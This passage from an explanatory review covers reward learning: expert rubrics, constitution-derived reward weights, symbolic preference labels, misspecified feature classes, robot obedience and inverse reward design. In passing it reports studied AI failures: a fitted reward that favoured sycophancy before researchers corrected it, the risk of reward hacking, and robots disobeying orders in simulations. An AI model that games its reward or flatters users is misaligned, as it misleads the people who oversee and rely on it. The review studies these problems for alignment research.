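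People can also write the criteria, and they do it much better than models on difficult cases. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers and had experts write a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. Judges were less accurate with rubrics written by models than with the experts' rubrics, a gap of 27 per cent. Models handled explicit instructions well but missed requirements that a person would take for granted, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly visitors. Zhang and colleagues chose many pairs in which the worse answer looked more impressive, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts.

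### Fitting weights to a constitution

A constitution avoids the work of writing a rubric for every prompt by setting out general principles for how a model should behave. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, describe an early version, Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares two answers under a list of principles and its choices replace people's judgments about harmlessness. Anyone can read the principles, but they don't show how the model weighs them against each other.

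Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) make the weights explicit in *From Constitutions to Control*. They used a language model to turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, such as how far an answer overstates its certainty. For their experiments they kept 89, mainly those on which the answers differed. A language model scored each answer on these criteria. The same model then read the whole constitution and ranked the answers. The researchers chose the weights that made these rankings most probable, using a version of the noisy-choice formula that covers rankings.

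One weight in the reward fitted for the model Gemma was plainly wrong because it rewarded sycophancy, which the constitution discourages. The researchers saw this in the list of weights and changed the reward to penalize sycophancy instead. Models trained on the corrected reward were much less likely to change their rating of a text based on whether the user liked it, even for types of text they had not trained on. This is a clear case of people reading a learned objective and fixing a mistake before training, which was easier because the mistake had its own line in the list.

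Sycophancy is hard to recognise in a single answer, because praise may be deserved. To score it, a judge compares the model's answer to the original prompt with its answer to a version from which another model has removed the user's opinion. An auditor has to understand this comparison to know what "sycophancy" means in the rubric.

Gaebler and colleagues checked the fitted rewards by comparing their rankings with those of five ordinary neural reward models. On questions where helpfulness and safety conflict, the rewards fitted with Gemma and Qwen agreed with the neural models about as closely as those models agreed with one another. The reward fitted with GPT-OSS agreed less, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.45, and agreement was lower on the other tasks. These comparisons measure only how similar the rankings are, not whether they are accurate, and Gaebler and colleagues caution that close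 agreement may be undesirable because neural reward models may themselves have learned to favour sycophancy.

A limited set of criteria can also keep out prejudice. In another experiment, the researchers altered the preference data so that it favoured jobs that match gender stereotypes. Models trained on neural rewards picked up the bias and applied it to film recommendations too. Models trained on rubric rewards hardly changed, because the rubric has a criterion for whether a response treats men and women differently, but none for which gender a recommendation favours.

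Here it helped that the class could not express the objective that seemed to fit the data best. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the researchers fitted the rubric's weights to unaltered rankings from three other tasks as well as the job data, but adjusted the neural models using only the job data.

The results also come from fairly weak optimisation, in which the researchers scored a fixed set of answers, picked the best one for each prompt and trained the model to imitate it. A model that generates new answers and keeps learning from their scores, as in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, has far more chances to find answers that the judge scores too highly. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be open to reward hacking under that kind of training.

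### Labels that anyone can recompute

Lyu and Rahmani give the language model a smaller role. In their method, Symbolic Preference Labeling, it only fills in a form with the topic of the user's request, whether the request asks for explicit steps, whether the answer refuses, and seven similar facts. Eight written rules turn the form into one of five verdicts, and a fixed ranking of the verdicts determines which of two answers is better.

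Suppose a student asks why a poison is dangerous and says the question is for a chemistry class. One answer explains why, and the other refuses. Under the rules, the explanation counts as "helpful compliance" and the refusal as "unjustified refusal", so the label favours the explanation. If the model wrongly records that the student asked for explicit steps, the two answers instead count as "harmful compliance" and "justified refusal", and the label favours the refusal.

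Anyone with the stored forms can repeat the calculation without a language model. Lyu and Rahmani reproduced all 465 of their training labels this way, and a solver confirmed that no two rules can give the same case different verdicts. But the calculation also reproduces the wrong label in the poison example, so someone has to check the forms separately.

They did this for the six entries about the request, using 200 prompts that six people had also classified. On the forms the model completed, its answers always matched the people's on whether a request involved fiction, but matched only 76 per cent of the time on whether it asked for explicit steps. All 43 of its mistakes on that entry were in the direction of the poison example. It failed to complete eight forms, all for harmful requests about self-harm, and wrote a refusal or a message of support instead. When Lyu and Rahmani had another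 language model fill in these six entries for the training prompts, 46 of the 465 labels reversed.

Lyu and Rahmani did not test whether people find more errors with these records, but the rules are short enough that a careful reader can find at least one omission. The form records whether an answer provides useful information but not whether that information is dangerous, so the rules label an answer "harmful compliance" when it responds to a request for help with something harmful by offering a safe alternative without refusing.

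## Noticing that the class is too small, and enlarging it

A careful reader can sometimes find what an objective leaves out. The data can also suggest that the class is too small, because a person whose true objective lies outside it will often make choices that no objective in the class explains well. Someone then has to enlarge the class, preferably while keeping the objective readable.

### When no candidate fits

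Most learners fix β, the measure of a person's reliability in the noisy-choice formula, before they see any data. Bobu and colleagues instead infer it together with the objective. If one candidate objective explains the person's behaviour well, the learner concentrates probability on that candidate and a high β. If none does, every candidate fits best with a low β, which suggests that the person wants something the class cannot express.

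In the carpet example, the person took route A in house 1 to avoid the nursery. Suppose she now takes D over C in house 2 for the same reason. If the class contains only a carpet weight $w$, the probability of both choices is

$$\sigma\big(\beta(w-2)\big)\;\sigma\big(-\beta(w+2)\big)$$

At β = 1, the best fit is $w$ = 0, which gives the two choices a joint probability of 0.014. Choosing at random gives them a probability of 0.25, so when β can vary too, the best fit has β = 0. If the class also includes a nursery weight, a carpet weight of 0 and a nursery weight of 5 give the choices a probability of 0.91 at β = 1.

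A β of zero could also mean that the person chooses at random. Repetition helps to rule this out. If she faces each choice ten times and always decides the same way, the probability of that record is about one in a million under random choice and 0.38 under the class with both weights. But she might also take the longer route in both houses because she has never noticed the shorter one. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a class that is too small from a wrong model of how people choose.

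They suggest several responses to a low β. A robot working alongside someone can stop and ask what she meant. A robot already carrying out a task can ignore the correction and continue. It can also plan using all its beliefs at once, which has a similar effect because at β = 0 every candidate predicts the same behaviour, so the person's input changes nothing.

### Tests on a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues tried this on the arm that moves cups. They used 19 possible weightings of speed, table and laptop, and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people guided the arm by hand.

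| Instruction | Feature in the class? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | 10 of 12 demonstrations gave a high β, with the correct weights |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low β for every weighting |
| Keep the cup away from your body, from a new starting position | No | Some demonstrations gave a high β for avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | A single demonstration was unclear, but all 12 together gave the correct weights |

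From the new starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot confidently learned the wrong objective. The carpet hid the nursery in house 1 in the same way. The table instruction caused the opposite problem. The robot's formula added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the best path went straight down to the table and stayed there, but people lowered the cup gradually, which looked like noise.

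The method also works when someone pushes the arm while it is moving. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, compare the person's effort with the least effort that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\,(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2)}$$

Here $u$ is the push, $u^*$ is the easiest push with the same effect on those features, and $k$ is the number of directions in which the person can push. Suppose the robot only knows about height above the table, and someone pushes with a force of 3 sideways and 1 downwards. A force of 1 straight down would have lowered the arm as much, so the difference in squared effort is 10 − 1 = 9. If they push 1 sideways and 3 downwards instead, the difference is 10 − 9 = 1, and the estimate of β is nine times higher. The mostly sideways push was probably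 meant to correct something other than height.

In a user study, 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the robot lacked the feature they were correcting, and regret was significantly lower when it estimated β than when it used a fixed value. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because ignoring a correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it what the person wanted. The 2018 and 2020 papers report the same user study, so it counts only once.

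### Larger classes make misfit harder to see

The authors' main reservation is that an expressive class may contain a candidate that explains the input even when the true objective is missing. Suppose the household robot also has a feature for doors, and in both houses only the nursery route passes through one. A penalty of 5 for doors then explains the two choices exactly as well as a penalty of 5 for the nursery. β stays high, nobody gets a warning, and the robot crosses the nursery in the next house where that route has no door.

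In such cases a small class can be safer, because its failure is easier to see. Tien and colleagues trained neural rewards that predicted new comparisons well but led the robots to behave wrongly, so a check on fit would probably not have caught the problem. Bobu and colleagues expect that only plentiful and varied data can expose misfit in an expressive class, since some candidate may explain each input separately, but eventually no single candidate will explain them all. A larger class therefore needs more data both to learn the right objective and to show that the class is wrong.

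This argument for small classes doesn't depend on anyone reading the objective. It requires varied data, since even the one-weight class produced no warning in house 1. It also requires someone who can respond to the warnings, because a very small class will produce them for many ordinary preferences, and a robot that ignores everything it cannot explain learns very little.

### A trial period of obedience

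*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) takes a different view of small classes. It considers a robot that receives an order from a person at every step and may disobey. The robot infers the person's weights from her orders and takes the action they favour. If she sometimes gives poor orders, this robot can do better than one that always obeys, provided it has the right features.

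In their simulations, robots that lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had followed every order. A robot with no feature for nurseries, for example, may treat the order to take route D as a mistake and take C. Robots with extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than robots that always obeyed, and eventually did as well as possible.

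Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks whether the weights it would infer from each order alone make that order the best choice. If the robot has the right features, nearly every order passes. But suppose the robot knows only the length of each route, and its owner orders the route of length 3 when others have lengths 2 and 4. That order fails, because no weight on length makes the middle route best. If many orders fail, the robot should keep obeying. With a trial of ten orders, the test improved the performance of robots that lacked features and did not harm that of robots with all the features.

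This test also gets weaker as the class grows. With ten possible actions, nine features are generally enough for any action the person orders to be the best choice under some weights, even if the person cares about none of those features.

Milli and colleagues conclude that giving a robot too many features is far better than giving it too few, which counts against restriction. A defender of small classes can reply that surplus features did no lasting harm in the simulations partly because the researchers drew the features independently at random, so no irrelevant feature could stand in for a relevant one the way the doors stood in for the nursery. Tien and colleagues did find harm from surplus inputs. The defender can also keep the small class and rely on obedience, but then someone has to give an order at every step, and few people would want a household robot that needed this.

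The best reply is that the simulations used weighted sums, in which every feature can have a name. A person can still read a list of 20 named weights, though it takes longer than reading a list of three. The advice is therefore a good reason to use a larger vocabulary, but a much weaker reason to give up on named features.

### Asking about a feature by name

A large vocabulary creates a practical problem because nobody can attend to everything while demonstrating a task. Someone who concentrates on keeping a cup upright may move it past a laptop at many different distances. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't mind the distance or wasn't paying attention to it.

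Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own β:

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the value of feature $i$ on trajectory $\tau$ and $\theta_i$ is its weight. If $\beta_i$ is zero, every value of $\theta_i$ predicts the same demonstrations. The robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were attending to them. It then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.

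Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The researchers measured how much three further demonstrations improved the learned reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst available trajectories. The reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when people first watched what the robot had learned. The changes were small, and the researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature. Still, watching the robot did not help people see what was missing, although they can often notice bad behaviour that way.

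A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two trajectories that differ in the doubtful feature. In simulation, when the robot could ask only a few questions, this did up to 30.8 per cent better than the standard way of choosing them. In a user study, both the better-targeted questions and the explanations of what to focus on improved the learned reward. Roy and Huang's learner chooses questions about formulas for a similar purpose.

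These methods make a large vocabulary easier to use, but they cannot add to it. Both start with a list of candidate features and use a language model to judge which ones matter for the task. The first method discards the rest, and the second gives them initial weights near zero. A language model would probably keep distance from people as a feature, but it might discard or underweight something that only this owner minds. In the second method, her answers may not be able to correct the low weight, because when the robot asks her to focus on certain features, it assumes that her answer contains no information about any others.

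### Teaching a missing feature

If nothing in the vocabulary fits, the person can teach the robot something new. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, describe a method, FERL, that works as follows:

1. Someone corrects the robot, and β falls below a threshold for the features it has.
2. The robot asks for feature traces. For the laptop, the person places the arm above it and moves the arm away until the distance feels safe. The feature should decrease all along the path.
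3. A small neural network learns the feature from pairs of positions on each trace, where the earlier position should score higher.
4. The robot adds the feature to its weighted sum with a weight of zero, then uses the original correction to update the weight.

A trace contains more information than a demonstration, which shows only that a whole path was good. The traces in the experiments had 39 positions on average, and a trace of that length gives 741 ordered pairs.

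In three tasks with one missing feature, FERL came closer to the true reward than a network that learned the reward directly from demonstrations, whatever the amount of data. The network also had the known features, and its demonstrations were longer than FERL's traces. Twelve people new to the method then taught features in a simulator. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones, and rewards built on them were still more accurate than the network's.

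However, the researchers told these people which feature to teach. An owner who corrects a robot usually knows what bothered her, but she may not know how to demonstrate something like comfort. The researchers also gave each network only the kind of input relevant to its feature, because training on the arm's positions and orientations together worked poorly due to accidental correlations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to teaching every feature from scratch. The extended method usually beat learning directly from demonstrations, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features in simulation.

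After this kind of expansion, the objective is still a short weighted sum, and the owner knows the new term's name and purpose. But the term itself is a neural network, so she can read that the robot penalises "nursery" by 5 without knowing where the network places the nursery's edge. She can check this network more easily than a whole neural reward because it computes only one feature. For features that depend on position, software can colour a map of the room by the feature's value, as the researchers did for 10,000 positions of the arm. If the colour stops halfway across the nursery, she can see the mistake and add another trace.

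Written criteria don't need a new network for each addition, since repairing a rubric means adding another sentence for the judge to interpret.

### A readable core with a neural remainder

A designer can also keep a readable reward and let a network learn whatever it misses:

$$r(s,a) = r_{\text{core}}(s,a) + r_{\text{net}}(s,a)$$

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) applies this approach to learning from preferences. Its network receives the core's value as an input, along with the state and action, which makes the network's task easier but also makes it easy for the network to cancel the core. If the network is flexible enough, the sum can equal any reward, whatever the core is. So without a limit on the network, a person who reads the core may learn nothing about what the robot will do.

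In *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026), a language model writes the core of the objective as code, a network learns the remainder from images, and the system limits each part to between −0.5 and 0.5 per step. The combination outperformed existing methods on ten simulated tasks and five with real robots. A vision-language model, which interprets images and video, compares clips of the robot's behaviour, and the system keeps the code that agrees best with those comparisons. Ni and colleagues explain that choosing code by task success alone can favour a robot that strikes a nail with the handle of the hammer.

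However, this limit gives an auditor almost no assurance. Over ten steps, the core's scores for two trajectories can differ by at most 10 points, and the remainder can shift the comparison by just as much in the opposite direction. If the designer clipped the remainder to 0.05 instead, it could shift the comparison by at most 1 point, so an auditor could rely on the core's ranking whenever its scores differed by more than that.

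A tight limit also restricts what the remainder can repair. Suppose the household robot's core is the length of the route. In house 2, route D is 2 longer than C, so the robot will avoid the nursery only if the network adds a penalty of more than 2 to C. A network that can add 2.5 can do this, but it can also cause a pointless detour of 2 wherever it has wrongly learned to penalise a wallpaper pattern. A network that can add only 1 can't cause either detour. The designer has to decide how large an omission the network may correct without anyone's approval.

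An auditor can look for omissions by comparing the robot's choices with and without the remainder. She needs to examine only the cases where the choices differ. If most of those involve a room with a cot, she can add a term for nurseries to the core and tighten the limit on the network. She can keep using the remainder to find missing terms, which makes more of the objective readable over time.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

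Inverse reward design leaves the written objective as it is and changes how the robot interprets it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that a designer wrote a reward because it produced good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. If $\tilde w$ are the weights she wrote, $w^*$ the true weights and $\tilde M$ that environment, then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big)$$

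where $\xi$ is a trajectory the robot would take in $\tilde M$ if it optimised $\tilde w$, and $\phi(\xi)$ lists its features. The written weights matter only through the behaviour they produce there. One of the paper's approximations makes this very clear, because the robot works out what it would have done in that environment, pretends that someone demonstrated it, and learns from the demonstration.

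In the paper's example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, but the robot then encounters lava, which her reward doesn't cover. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in her lava-free environment, so the robot cannot rule that reward out. If it also plans cautiously, it goes around the lava. This worked even when the designer had built no lava detector and the robot had to rely on raw observations.

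Suppose the household robot's designer wrote "length + 3 × carpet" for house 1. If the robot treats this as evidence, it can infer only that route A was good there, so the carpet and nursery weights must add up to more than 2. Suppose each weight could be as high as 10, and house 2 also has a route E of length 6 that avoids both the carpet and the nursery. The robot compares the worst possible costs, 12 for C, 14 for D and 6 for E, and takes E. The true cost of E is 6, compared with 7 for C and 4 for D, so caution reduces the regret from 3 to 2. If house 2 had no route E, the same rule would choose C and wake the baby, so the robot would do better to ask.

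*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and combines them as evidence about one true reward. She could write "length + 3 × carpet" for house 1 and "length − 3 × carpet" for house 2, since each produces the right route in its own house. The two rewards contradict each other as statements of what she wants, but as evidence they leave only objectives in which the nursery weight exceeds the carpet weight by more than 2, even though neither reward mentions the nursery.

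This works only if the robot's set of possible true objectives includes the nursery, but that set does not have to be readable. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes only that the robot can do Bayesian inference over it. The designer can therefore write objectives in a small, readable class while the robot considers a much larger one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise treats the true reward as unknown and too complex to codify exactly, and the reward the system optimises as an approximation of it.

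The drawback is that the formula no longer determines what the robot does. An auditor who reads "length + 3 × carpet" would not expect the robot to take the longest route in house 2, and a proof about the formula would not cover that choice. To predict it, she also has to know which house the designer had in mind, how cautious the robot is, and which other objectives it considers possible. A cautious robot may also avoid a harmless new rug for the same reason it avoids lava, and its owner cannot find that reason in the formula.
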